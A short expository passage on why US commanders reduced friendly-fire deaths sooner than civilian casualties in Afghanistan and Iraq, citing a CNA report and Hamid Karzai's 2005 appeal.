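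Commanders' caution is likely to protect their own troops better than it protects civilians. CNA reports that US forces dealt with friendly fire relatively early in Afghanistan and Iraq, while civilian casualties remained a serious problem for years. It attributes the difference partly to technology, because friendly units can carry identification equipment and report their positions, and civilians cannot. But commanders also had more immediate reasons to act when the dead were their own soldiers. In 2005, President Hamid Karzai publicly asked the international force in Afghanistan to reduce civilian casualties, but the force did not make the changes that worked until 2009.
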